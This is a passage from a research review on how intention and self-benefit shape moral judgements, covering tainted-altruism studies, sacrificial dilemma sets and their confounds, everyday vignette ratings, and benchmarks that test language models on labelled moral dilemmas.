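The volunteer and the department-store owner both acted in order to gain, so those experiments can't show whether people object to the gain or to the motive. Carlson and Zaki separated the two. In their first study, 287 participants read about good deeds such as giving blood. In some stories the agent acted in order to get a gift card, impress friends or feel good, and in others she got the same thing as a result. Ratings ran from −5 to 5, and a positive rating means more altruistic than selfish.

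| What the act brings about | As a by-product | As the motive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Material gain | 2.54 | −0.88 |
| Social gain | 2.56 | −0.39 |
| Good feelings | 3.16 | 2.23 |
| Help for others only | 3.24 | 3.25 |

People gave the agent somewhat less credit when she received a gift card she had not sought, but they rated her as more selfish than altruistic when she acted in order to get it. People who read about the deed with no mention of gain or motive rated it 3.06, so they apparently assumed good motives unless told otherwise.

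A second study, with 406 participants, found the same pattern. It also included neutral acts, such as going to the cinema, which scored 0.32, while good deeds done for material gain scored −0.96. Harrell and Traeger (2026), in *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, also found that people see self-interested helpers as less altruistic than those who do not help at all, and *Good deeds gone bad*, an entry in FORRT's online replication atlas, records the outcome as successful. These are ratings of altruism and selfishness, so they don't imply that people would prefer a donor to do something neutral instead.

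### Inferring the motive

Carlson and Zaki told readers why the agent acted. Outside experiments, people usually have to guess the reason, and two studies from 2026 suggest that their guesses depend on what the agent seems to be claiming.

Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, argues that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who give something up to help. Someone who benefits from helping and still appears to claim these rewards then looks like a cheat. If so, being open about the benefit should protect him. Hafenbrädl repeated the story of the lovesick volunteer with 798 participants and again found a lower rating for the homeless shelter (4.63) than for the coffee shop (5.33). In another version, the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. The ratings were then almost equal, at 5.07 for the shelter and 5.09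 for the coffee shop. The gap closed partly because the coffee shop rating fell, so his openness seems to have counted slightly against him there.

In a second scenario, the owner of a beach resort cleans up a beach to attract tourists. People rated him 6.53 when he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 when he kept quiet about it, although he made the same money either way. An owner who renovated his kitchen and pool instead got 7.15. But an earlier version compared him with an owner who built a road to his resort, and there people thought better of the owner who cleaned the beach, even when he advertised it. Tainted altruism reappeared in that version only after Hafenbrädl controlled for how beneficial people thought each act was, which is the main reason to think well of cleaning a beach.

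The kind of reward also matters. Hafenbrädl had 401 people at a business school rate good deeds done for various rewards. Participants rated people who helped in order to win praise, liking, trust or status below people who had just bought a book or gone for a walk. They rated people who helped in order to feel good above both. This agrees with Carlson and Zaki's finding that observers judge helpers less harshly for seeking a good feeling than for seeking a gift card.

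Even a good motive can arouse suspicion if the agent announces it. Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues (2026), in *Charity or Solidarity?*, ran seven studies with 1,690 participants on donors who gave out of generosity or a sense of justice. When the researchers stated the motives, the generous donor often came off better. In the first study, 64 of 100 participants thought him the more genuine of the two. When the donors described their own motives, people judged both less favourably, and they thought the generous one less moral and more concerned with his reputation. Readers of a story therefore get different evidence when the narrator says "she wanted to help" than when the agent says it of herself.

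### Readier to act, harsher on others

The dilemma studies suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice someone when they themselves are among those saved, whereas the charity studies show that people judge others less favourably for gains that harm nobody. These findings are compatible, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Someone who imagines herself in the lifeboat wants to live, which directly affects what she would do but gives an onlooker no reason to think the killing right. Lord Coleridge made a similar point when he conceded that judges must often set standards they could not meet themselves.

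An onlooker also has to work out what the agent wanted. If the driver swerves to save five strangers, concern for them is the most likely explanation. If she is one of the five, she might have swerved only to save herself, so the same act is weaker evidence that she cares about other people. The driver knows, or thinks she knows, her own motive. This could explain why people would judge such an act more leniently when it is their own, even if they apply the same standard to themselves and others.

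Hafenbrädl's theory probably explains less about the lifeboat, because a passenger who kills to survive is seldom asking for praise. The charity experiments also don't show that people would condemn her more than a passenger who killed only to save others. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same killing with and without a benefit to the agent, and as either the reader's act or a stranger's. Each time, they would have to ask both whether the killing is acceptable and how much the agent is to blame. Sachdeva and colleagues did part of this in a third study, with 184 participants. They varied whether the reader or somebody else was on the footbridge and found, as predicted, that this changed how much people preferred self-sacrifice to pushing another person. None of their versions had the agent push someone to save himself.

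## Dilemmas and vignettes in which both features were measured

Most experiments on intention leave out any gain to the agent, and most experiments on gain do not distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. A few researchers have varied both features in one set of stories, or asked people to rate both. Their results are evidence about whether people still care about intention when the agent is among those who benefit.

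### From Moore's dilemmas to the revised set

Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), in *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, asked people how morally appropriate it would be for them to kill one person to save others. The 24 dilemmas varied how directly the participant would kill, whether the participant was also at risk, whether the victim would die anyway, and whether the killing was intentional. All four features affected the answers, and people approved of more sacrifices when they were in danger themselves. People who did better on working memory tests also found certain kinds of killing more appropriate, and judged more consistently.

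Christensen and colleagues pointed out that whenever the participant in these dilemmas would kill directly, the death was a means. Of the twelve dilemmas with indirect killing, six made the death a means and six made it a side effect. Comparing all the means with all the side effects therefore also compares direct with indirect killing. Comparing only the indirect killings is fairer, but it can't show whether intention matters when someone kills directly.

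Christensen and colleagues wrote their revised set partly to fill this gap. They started from 48 dilemmas by Moore's and Greene's groups and dropped two that required unlikely acrobatics on a cliff. That left 23 stories, each with a "personal" and an "impersonal" version. In the personal version the agent carries out the harm herself, and in the impersonal version she only starts a process that causes it. This sense of "personal" is looser than personal force, because an agent who uses a tool can still count as carrying out the harm herself.

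They also removed details that might bias readers' judgements. In an earlier version of a story about a nuclear power plant, the reader could stop an accident by pushing the foreman into the fuel rods, and had already learned that the plant was probably breaking safety rules. Readers may have found it easier to sacrifice a foreman who seemed partly responsible, so the new version omits this detail. They also cut the assurance in two other stories that nobody would ever find out, because it might have led people to think about punishment instead of right and wrong.

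Christensen and colleagues revised Modified Euthanasia so that only others would benefit from the killing. In the story, a soldier may reveal a secret under torture. The secret was originally the location of the camp where the reader's own group was staying, so killing the soldier would have protected the reader too. They changed it to the location of another important camp. In their self-beneficial stories, the agent is saved along with others, so a story's benefit label can depend on a detail as small as which camp is at risk.

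### Five questions that decide the intention label

Christensen and colleagues break each story into a chain of five links to decide whether a death is a means or a side effect. They illustrate this method with Burning Building and Iceberg, the story of the falling hatch.

| Link | Burning Building | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Action: what does the agent do? | Uses the victim's body | Pushes open an emergency hatch |
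| Intention: why? | To break through burning debris | To let oxygen into the upper part of the boat |
| Mechanism: does something independent of the agent kill the victim? | No | Yes, the falling hatch |
| Death: how does the victim die? | In the fire | From a blow to the head |
| Rescue: what saves the others? | The victim's body clears the debris | The oxygen reaches them |
| Label | Instrumental | Accidental |

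Whether the rescue depends on what happens to the victim seems to matter most, and this is another form of the counterfactual test. The people in the burning building escape because of what the agent does with the victim, whereas those on the boat would still be able to breathe if the hatch hit no one.

The mechanism link is harder to apply. A fire is as independent of the agent as a falling hatch, but Christensen and colleagues record an independent mechanism only for Iceberg. Annotators also can't decide the label from this link alone, because in 12 of the dilemmas the agent only starts the process that kills the victim, and the death still counts as a means. An annotator who relied on it would probably be labelling how directly the agent kills.

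The closeness problem also arises here. Christensen and colleagues define instrumental harm as requiring the victim's death, but the people in Burning Building need only a body heavy enough to break the debris, and they would escape even if the victim survived. In Rescue 911, a helicopter will crash with everyone aboard unless the reader throws out a patient to make it lighter. The others need to lose the patient's weight, so neither his body nor his death is useful to them. An annotator who took the definition literally would have to label both deaths side effects. If she asked instead whether the plan uses the victim, she would label the death in Burning Building a means but might hesitate over the one in Rescue 911.

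Christensen and colleagues' stories about "accidental" harm each state the harm in advance, although the researchers once describe such harms as unforeseen. In another version of Burning Building, for example, an emergency system puts out the fire but leaves the injured without air. To check whether repeating the harm in the question mattered for side-effect stories like this one, they gave 21 students a question that repeated it and 22 students one that didn't. They found no difference in the answers and concluded that students had understood the harm from the story. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result doesn't support reading "accidental" as "unforeseen".

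The two versions of Burning Building also differ in more than intention. In one, the agent handles the victim's body and the harm is a means, while in the other she activates a system and the harm is a side effect. Sixteen of the 23 personal dilemmas in the set involve harm as a means, but only 12 of the 23 impersonal ones do, so the intention label must change between the two versions of at least four stories.

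### What the students answered

Christensen and colleagues gave all 46 dilemmas to 43 students in Spain, who answered on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). All four features affected the average answer.

| Feature | Readier to act | Less ready to act |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directness | Impersonal: 4.72 | Personal: 4.07 |
| Evitability | Victim would die anyway: 4.63 | Victim would have lived: 4.15 |
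| Intention | Side effect: 4.55 | Means: 4.24 |
| Benefit | Agent and others: 4.51 | Others only: 4.28 |

Benefit had the smallest effect, which only just reached statistical significance. Almost all of it came from the 13 men, whose readiness to act averaged 5.14 in self-beneficial stories and 4.44 when only others benefited. The 30 women averaged 4.24 and 4.21. Christensen and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about sex differences from so few people. The same caution should apply to the overall effect, which would have been much smaller in a sample with fewer men like these.

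The averages for intention and benefit also conceal an interaction between the two.

| Who benefits | Side effect | Means |
|---|---:|---:|
| Others only | 4.68 | 3.87 |
| The agent and others | 4.42 | 4.60 |

Students were much more willing to cause a death as a side effect than to use someone as a means when only others benefited, but the order reversed when they would also save themselves. Self-benefit made them more willing to use someone as a means (by 0.73 points) and less willing to cause a death as a side effect (by 0.27). The overall effect of 0.23 points is the average of these two opposite changes, so it isn't accurate for either kind of harm.

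The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence for the reversal. If benefit made no difference to the effect of intention in these stories, an interaction this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The reversed gap is only about 0.18 points, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). Christensen and colleagues made four comparisons to interpret the interaction. Because each one adds to the risk of a chance result, they suggest a stricter threshold of 0.0125. The reversed gap does not meet this threshold, but the gap of 0.81 points when only others benefited easily does.

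The effect of intention, measured as the gap between side effects and means, was 0.51 points in personal dilemmas and 0.11 in impersonal ones, which resembles the interaction Greene and his colleagues found. The effect was 0.52 when the victim would otherwise have lived and 0.11 when the victim was going to die anyway. Neither 0.11 gap was statistically significant. Self-benefit, by contrast, made students readier to act by 0.45 points in impersonal dilemmas and made practically no difference in personal ones.

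In Christensen's data, the effect of self-benefit was 0.14 points when the victim would have lived and 0.32 points when the victim would die anyway, a difference well within what chance could produce. In the study of bilingual speakers, self-benefit mattered less when the victim would die anyway. The two studies therefore neither confirm nor clearly contradict each other.

### Psychology or particular stories?

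To explain the interaction, Christensen and colleagues suggest that people feel less conflict when an act serves their own interests, but feel torn if they can save themselves only by causing collateral damage. As evidence, they cite a separate group of 62 students, who rated how emotionally arousing each dilemma was without having to decide anything. Harm as a side effect was more arousing than harm as a means when the reader's own life was at stake, but tended to be less arousing when only others were in danger.

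Students also tended to refuse to act in the more arousing dilemmas. Across the 46 dilemmas, the first group's arousal ratings accounted for about 34% of the variation in the second group's readiness to act. So distress may be why students refused to save themselves when doing so would cause harm as a side effect. But self-beneficial dilemmas were more arousing overall, and students were more ready to act in them, so arousal can't be the whole explanation.

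A second group of raters also can't rule out other differences between the stories, because both groups read the same ones. If the stories that combine self-benefit with a side effect happen to be unusually gruesome, people will find them more arousing and refuse more often, however they are labelled.

The number of stories makes this a serious worry. The paper gives 23 self-beneficial dilemmas in one sentence, but its own breakdowns by directness and by intention each add up to 22, with 24 in which only others benefit. By the second breakdown, the interaction between intention and benefit rests on these numbers of dilemmas:

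| Who benefits | Side effect | Means |
|---|---:|---:|
| Others only | 8 | 16 |
| The agent and others | 10 | 12 |

Adding the other two features divides the dilemmas into 16 combinations, or cells, because each of the four features has two values. A cell therefore contains fewer than three dilemmas on average. Christensen and colleagues explain that they could not fill the cells evenly because they relied on existing material. Only seven dilemmas combine direct killing with a side effect, and they are spread over four cells, so at least one cell contains a single dilemma.

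The reported averages are consistent with weighting every cell equally, however few stories it contains. Each average in the table of answers combines four cells, so a story that is alone in its cell makes up a quarter of that average. If students rated that story one point lower for a reason unrelated to its labels, such as an especially horrible way to die, the average would fall by 0.25 points. This is more than the reversed gap, so one unusual story with self-benefit and a side effect would be enough to produce the reversal.

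The statistical tests don't protect against this. They treat the 43 students as a sample from a larger population but the 46 stories as the only ones that exist, so they estimate whether other students would answer in the same way, not whether new stories with the same labels would produce the same pattern. Testing more students would make the averages more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. To generalise beyond these stories, the analysis would have to treat them as a sample too, and allow for differences between stories that have the same labels. It could hardly estimate those differences with one or two stories in a cell.

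Greene and his colleagues had earlier reported that people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, but this result turned out to depend on a few stories. According to Christensen and colleagues, McGuire and others reanalysed the data and found that the key effect disappeared when they removed what they called "poorly endorsed items". Christensen and colleagues found no such difference in response time with their revised dilemmas.

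The number of people saved also varies, from five in some of the revised stories to thousands in others, and Christensen and colleagues did not analyse its effect. If fewer people are saved on average in the stories where the agent is in danger, part of the apparent effect of self-benefit could be due to this difference in numbers.

A better design would use the same story in every condition. In Burning Building, the reader could be trapped with five other people or standing safely outside, and could free the group either by using the victim's body or by activating the emergency system. A researcher could write four such versions of thirty or forty different stories and compare the versions of each story. The large gap when only others benefit is believable because it agrees with a good deal of other research on harm as a means. Until someone runs such a study, the reversal is better treated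 as a hypothesis, including by researchers who reuse these dilemmas with language models.

### Rating everyday stories

Researchers can ask people how far each feature is present in a story, instead of sorting stories into two categories. *Behavioral norms for condensed moral vignettes* (Knutson, Krueger and colleagues, 2010) used this method on real events. In an earlier project, 100 adults in Southern California had been given cue words such as "guilty" and "honest" and had described 758 moral experiences from their own lives. Knutson and colleagues shortened these to 312 vignettes of about 43 words each. Thirty people then rated the vignettes on 13 scales, including harm to others, benefit to others, benefit to the agent, premeditation and moral appropriateness.

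The stories describe much more ordinary situations than a burning building. *Moral decision-making is altered in patients with schizophrenia* quotes one story from a short version of the set, about someone who gets tired of talking to a grandmother and leaves after falsely claiming to have to go to work.

Kruepke and colleagues (2018), in *A Brief Assessment Tool for Investigating Facets of Moral Judgment*, repeated the exercise with far more raters. They chose 117 of the vignettes, divided them into three sets of 39, and had 661 students rate one set each. Over 200 people rated each story, so one unusual opinion has little effect on its average. The collection also has many more stories than Christensen's, but they were not written in matched versions, so two stories that differ in self-benefit will usually differ in many other ways.

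Both groups of researchers summarised the ratings using factor analysis, which groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together from story to story and replaces each group with one underlying score, called a factor. For example, if stories with more harm also tend to be more illegal, a single factor may capture much of both. Both studies found three factors, which the researchers named norm violation, social affect and intention, based on the scales each one covered. The "intention" factor mainly covered premeditation and self-benefit.

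A loading measures how closely a scale follows a factor. In Knutson's analysis it is the correlation between the two, so it lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of the variation in the scale's ratings that the factor explains. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) reprints Knutson's loadings beside its own, which come from 25 people in Tehran who rated 150 of the vignettes in Persian.

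| Scale | Loading on "intention", United States | Loading on "intention", Iran |
|---|---:|---:|
| Premeditation | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Self-benefit | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Harm to others | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Moral appropriateness | −0.12 | −0.06 |

In the American data, the factor accounts for about 60% of the variation in self-benefit (0.77 squared). This may overstate how closely planning and self-benefit are connected, because Knutson's technique, principal component analysis, gives high loadings when only two scales define a factor. Two scales analysed by themselves, with a correlation of only 0.3, would each have a loading of 0.81 on their common factor. Yazdanpanah and colleagues used a method that counts only the variation the scales share, and their loadings imply a correlation of roughly 0.4.

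A correlation of that size would not be surprising in stories about everyday life, because people who lie to an employer or cheat in an exam often plan it and usually expect to gain. But a collection with more planned kindnesses and fewer planned lies might not show it. When Yazdanpanah and colleagues reduced the set to 40 vignettes, a third scale, which measured how far other people were involved, loaded on the "intention" factor along with planning and self-benefit.

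### Planning is not using harm as a means

Nobody in these studies rated whether a harm was a means or a side effect. The closest scale measured how far the agent had planned the act, which is different, as some of the earlier cases show.

| | Planned in advance | Decided on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | The terror bomber destroys a hospital to frighten the enemy | The passer-by pushes the heavy man off the footbridge |
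| Harm as a side effect | The tactical bomber destroys a facility next to a hospital | The bystander turns the trolley onto the workman |

Both bombers may have spent weeks preparing their raids, so raters should give them similar scores for planning. The two people who see a trolley heading toward five workmen have only seconds to think, so both should get low scores. The planning scores therefore would not show which agent in either pair uses harm as a means.

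A vignette can score high on planning without involving harm. Kruepke and colleagues sorted their vignettes into groups with similar ratings, and one group that scored high on planning consisted of compassionate acts, such as a husband supporting his wife through cancer treatment. In Knutson's data, harm to others has a loading of almost exactly zero on the "intention" factor, so the factor doesn't measure intention to harm.

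This also helps to explain why moral appropriateness has almost no connection with the factor. Planning may make a kind act seem more admirable and a dishonest one seem worse, and in a set that contains both, the two effects can cancel out. The result therefore doesn't show that people who judge everyday acts don't care about intention.

Kruepke and colleagues suggest that social norms may play the largest role in moral judgement, followed by social emotions and then intention. They base this order on how much variation each factor explains, which depends heavily on the scales they included. Five of the ten scales mainly measure norm violation and only two measure "intention", so norm violation was likely to explain more variation whatever people care about. The variation is also in the ratings of all ten features, so it does not show how much any one feature changes a verdict.

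The self-benefit ratings are useful by themselves because they record how much people think the agent gained, without requiring a guess about the agent's motive. A combined "intention" score is much less useful for separating the two features, because if verdicts changed with it, the reason could be either the planning or the gain. Neither explanation would show whether people distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect.

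## Labelled dilemmas used to test language models

Researchers need stories that label intention and self-benefit separately to distinguish a language model's response to one from its response to the other. They have had experts label published stories, had a language model write stories to fit a causal structure, and used a program to turn labels chosen in advance into text and pictures. Each method leaves different reasons to be unsure why a model answers "means" and "side effect" stories differently.

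### Experts label published stories

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) transcribed 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers, including the one by Christensen and colleagues. Two experts labelled each story for five features, and 25 people recruited online answered yes or no to the question at the end.

Under their definitions, harm is a means if it is necessary to produce the outcome and a side effect if it is not. An act is self-beneficial if the agent benefits from it and other-beneficial if only other people do. As in Christensen's set, though, the agent never kills purely to save herself. Their label for personal force covers every agent who is directly involved in producing the harm, so it is broader than the sense used in this report, which is bodily effort. The remaining features are evitability and the "locus of intervention", meaning whether the agent acts on the thing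 that threatens people, such as a runaway train, or on its potential victims.

To measure how much each feature matters, Nie and colleagues calculated its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of a "yes" when the feature is present rather than absent:

AMCE(j) = Σ Y(n,k) T(j,k) / Σ T(j,k) − Σ Y(n,k) (1 − T(j,k)) / Σ (1 − T(j,k))

Y(n,k) is the nth answer to story k, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. T(j,k) is 1 if story k has feature j and 0 if it doesn't. Each Σ runs over all the answers to all the stories, so the first fraction is the share of yes answers in stories with the feature and the second is the share in stories without it. If people say yes to 55% of side-effect stories and 45% of the others, the AMCE of "side effect" is 0.10. The printed formula also sums over the features, but this version takes one feature at a time, as the accompanying example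 does. For language models, Y is the probability the model assigns to "yes". Probabilities were not available for the chat models, so a yes counted as 1, a no as 0 and a "not sure" as 0.5.

The findings are now historical, because the newest models in the test were GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and the first version of Anthropic's Claude.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Means or side effect | More accepting of side effects | No model had a clear preference |
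| Who benefits | Favoured acts that also save the agent | Two small GPT-3 models and Claude leaned the same way; GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT and GPT-4 favoured benefit to others |
| Evitability | More accepting if the victim would die anyway | ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 leaned strongly the same way |
| Personal force | Less accepting when the agent uses it | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed |

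People disagreed about many of the stories. In 29 of the 62, between 40% and 60% said yes, and Nie and colleagues classed these as ambiguous. GPT-4 matched the human answer (yes, no or ambiguous) in 42% of stories, more than any other model, but a program that always answered "not sure" would have matched it in 47%. GPT-4 did better on the stories where most people agreed. Given one story that most people approved of and one that most rejected, it ranked the two correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

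A model may show no preference for side effects because it fails to detect the difference or because the difference doesn't affect its answer. As a partial check, Nie and colleagues had models label the stories themselves after seeing a few examples. Labels from text-davinci-002, an older GPT-3.5 model, matched the experts' 71% of the time across the five moral features, compared with about half the time for guessing.

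They also examined ten moral stories per model on which the model had disagreed with people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had not misstated the facts in any of them. The larger models seemed to choose the same action, usually a passive one, whatever the circumstances, although they did choose to sacrifice themselves. A model that answers no in nearly every story will have an AMCE close to zero for every feature. This can't fully explain why intention had no clear effect on GPT-4's answers, since evitability did affect them, but it may have made a modest preference harder to detect. The 62 stories are also too few to rule out a small preference.

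The gap between people and models over self-benefit depends partly on what the question means. Nie and colleagues call the task one of moral permissibility, but they describe the human result as people being more likely to save themselves, which is about what people would do. They note that people often act in their own interest but want others to be altruistic. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers may have learned how people want others to act. GPT-4's preference for benefiting others might then resemble how people judge others' conduct, while the human answers in the data resemble what people would choose for themselves.

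It is also unclear whether a model should copy people here. Nie and colleagues suggest that we may want a lifeless system to put others first. Prompting the same model in different ways also changed its leaning on self-benefit considerably, but hardly affected its leaning on evitability. When the researchers searched for a prompt that would bring text-davinci-002 closer to the human answers, the best one they found was "James is a consequentialist", which raised overall agreement from 32% to 40%.

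### Confounded labels

The AMCE was designed for experiments in which researchers assign features at random, so that stories with and without a feature are alike on average in every other way. Nie and colleagues applied it to stories that other researchers had written for other purposes. Two features may often occur together in such stories, in which case a simple difference in averages for one feature also includes some of the effect of the other.

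In the 46 dilemmas by Christensen and colleagues, the agent does the harm directly in 7 of the 18 stories where harm is a side effect and in 16 of the 28 where it is a means. Under the broad definition, doing the harm directly counts as personal force. Suppose that people approve of 60% of acts without personal force and 40% of acts with it, and that intention makes no difference to them.

| | Stories with personal force (40% approval) | Stories without (60% approval) | Average approval |
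|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side effect | 7 | 11 | 52.22% |
| Means | 16 | 12 | 48.57% |

The averages differ by about 3.7 points, so an AMCE calculated from these answers would make it look as if people prefer side effects, although we have assumed that they don't care. The gap arises because personal force occurs in 57% of the "means" stories and only 39% of the side-effect stories, and 20% of that 18-point difference is about 3.7 points.

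We can remove the error by comparing stories that are alike in personal force. With personal force, approval is 40% whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and without it approval is 60% either way. The gap between means and side effect is zero in both comparisons, and so is the average. Christensen and colleagues seem to have averaged their results this way, which avoids this error.

Regression does the same job when there are many features. We look for the values of a, b and c that best fit

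approval = a + b × (personal force) + c × (means)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In this example the best values are a = 60, b = −20 and c = 0, so the regression correctly assigns the whole effect to personal force. If the effect of intention is larger when the agent uses personal force, as it was for Christensen's students, the equation needs a further term for the two together. Without that term, c is an average that may fit neither kind of story.

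Neither method can correct for a feature that nobody has labelled, such as the number of people saved.

The same error can affect comparisons of self-benefit, because harm as a means is rarer in Christensen's self-beneficial stories (12 of 22) than in the others (16 of 24). If people rated stories with harm as a means 20 points lower and ignored self-benefit, they would still rate the self-beneficial stories 2.4 points higher on average. This could explain a small part of the human preference that Nie and colleagues found, if the rest of their stories are similarly unbalanced.

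Their result on intention is harder to dismiss in this way. The answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 went against personal force, so the imbalance in Christensen's stories would have made the models appear to favour side effects even if they didn't. Yet neither model's answers showed a clear preference, though some other imbalance could have hidden one.

### A causal template generates the story

Fränken and colleagues avoided much of the imbalance by producing every version of every story. Their templates vary three features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. They do not vary who benefits. For each scenario, GPT-4 supplied an agent, an opportunity to act, a good result, a harm, and two other causes of that harm, one that the agent could prevent and one that nobody could. A program then joined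 the pieces into sentences. The collection contains 400 stories, with eight versions of each of 50 scenarios.

In one scenario, Noor is an architect who can renovate a city park. The work will improve the facilities, but residents will temporarily lose a place they love. In one version, they would keep the park if Noor did nothing. In another, the city has ordered construction there, so they would lose it anyway. In a third, a colleague is about to do the renovation and Noor lets it go ahead. The wording is otherwise almost unchanged, so an unrelated detail is unlikely to explain any difference in answers between versions.

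The comparison between means and side effects is less tightly controlled. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish the two when it wrote both in one response, so Fränken and colleagues requested them separately and supervised that stage themselves. The two versions might therefore differ in more than causal structure. The researchers checked one likely difference by asking 80 people to rate how good or bad the consequences were in ten of the scenarios, and found no credible difference between the "means" and "side effect" versions.

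A more serious doubt is whether the "means" stories describe a means. In the version with that label, Noor's renovation "requires temporarily depriving the community" of the park. But if residents could somehow keep using the park during the work, the facilities would improve just as much and Noor would have as much reason to go ahead. By the counterfactual test, their loss is therefore a side effect. Closing the park could be seen as a step in the plan, but the residents' disappointment would still not be one, which is the closeness problem again. The story also contains the phrase "as a means to", so a reader might respond to the words of the label without working out how the harm is connected to the goal.

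In the main experiment, 100 people each read 16 stories from the same ten scenarios, all with mild harms and mild benefits. They rated how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. The table gives the estimated differences with 95% credible intervals. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
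|---|---:|---:|
| Means compared with side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable compared with inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action compared with omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As the researchers had predicted, people found harm as a means slightly less permissible. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people judged harmful actions slightly more permissible than omissions. Fränken and colleagues write that this second difference was not credible, but the interval they report excludes zero.

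Whether the harm was avoidable affected the intention ratings more than whether it was labelled a means or a side effect. When residents would lose the park anyway because of the city's order, readers were less inclined to think that Noor intended their loss, even though the order doesn't change what her plan requires. Ordinary readers evidently consider more than the structure the label records when judging whether a harm was intended.

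Two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, rated the same stories. Both rated harm as a means less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect, and evitable harm less permissible and more intended than inevitable harm. Neither clearly distinguished actions from omissions. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63, but their intention ratings at only 0.30. Their intention ratings were often neutral or the lowest possible, which left little variation to compare.

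GPT-4 therefore distinguished means from side effects in these stories but showed no clear preference in those that Nie and colleagues used. Several differences between the tests could explain this. A rating scale can show a slight preference that a yes-or-no answer would hide. The harms in the generated stories are mild, and a model that refuses to endorse any killing may still give a judgement about closing a park. The phrase "as a means to" may also have helped GPT-4 draw the distinction. A fair test would give one model both sets of stories, with the same question and scale.

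Fränken and colleagues describe the effects they found in people as rather weak. They suggest that some readers may have assumed that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make evitable harm harder to distinguish from inevitable harm. Their results also come from only ten of the 50 scenarios, so we can't tell what results the other 40 would give.

### Choosing the labels before writing the story

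Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, automated more of the process. Their benchmark, Moral Dilemma Simulation, tests models that accept pictures as well as text. A program varies each of 23 dilemmas by turning three factors on or off: personal force, "intention of harm" and "self-benefit". It uses every combination, which gives eight variants of each dilemma and 184 in all. The program also chooses the characters' species, age, profession and other attributes, and puts these choices into a text template. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites the text in more natural English, and another program draws the scene in the style of a simple video game. The full set contains 84,240 samples.

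The "intention of harm" label distinguishes harm that is a necessary means from harm that is a foreseen side effect, and "self-benefit" means that the agent gains from the outcome. Each label appears equally often with each of the others across the 184 variants, so personal force can't be mistaken for intention as it was in the example from Christensen's set.

This holds only if the finished stories fit their labels, and some of the published examples don't. In one, an elderly person may attend a National Day ceremony and receive a bonus if she swears an oath that conflicts with her beliefs. The story is labelled as involving personal force, intended harm and self-benefit, but the oath involves no force and has no obvious victim, unless she counts as harming herself. Another item is listed as Footbridge but describes a driver whose brakes have failed and who can turn away from six people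 and hit three others, which is much closer to Switch. Changing a label can evidently mean replacing the whole situation, so two variants of one dilemma may differ in more than the labelled feature.

"Self-benefit" also covers very different gains. In the published examples, the agent receives a bonus for ignoring a theft of food, favours a colleague who owes her money, or relieves her own anxiety by going with her child to a party. An average over these stories and those in which the agent saves her own life may not be accurate for either group.

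GPT-4.1-mini's rewriting could also produce stories that no longer match their labels. Its instructions cover fluency, the list of characters and the final yes-or-no question, but do not include preserving the connection between the harm and the goal. Yang and colleagues describe no check by human readers that the rewritten stories still match their labels. They had Google's Gemini write captions for the pictures, and showed that words in the captions fell into groups corresponding to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. This is evidence that a story about unwashed hands comes across as one about purity, but not that a harm labelled "means" is a means.

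The six models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the dilemmas in three forms: the text alone, the model's own written description of the picture with the text it had read from the picture, and the picture itself with the text inside it.

Yang and colleagues report the effects as log odds. The odds of a yes are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and 80% gives odds of 4. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In a regression on log odds, a feature's coefficient is the amount the feature adds to the log odds, and adding to the logarithm multiplies the odds. A coefficient of −0.42 multiplies the odds by about 0.66, so a model that would act in half of the side-effect stories would act in about 40% of those where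 harm is a means. A coefficient of zero means the feature makes no difference.

| Model and feature | Text | Description | Picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, intention of harm | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, intention of harm | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, self-benefit | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

In text, LLaMA was less willing to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, and LLaVA was less willing to act when it would benefit. Both tendencies weakened in the descriptions and reversed in the pictures. The Qwen models' responses to self-benefit changed similarly. Gemini was consistent across the three forms, but more favourable to self-benefit than the other models in each.

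Yang and colleagues infer from these reversals that pictures weaken the models' objection to using people and make them more self-interested, but their other results suggest a more general explanation. In a separate set of dilemmas, they varied how many people would live and die. LLaMA's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 in text as the trade-off became more favourable, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 in pictures. Since the number of people saved barely affected its responses to pictures, LLaMA was probably failing to process much of the story. Its coefficient of +0.06 for intention may reflect the same general insensitivity.

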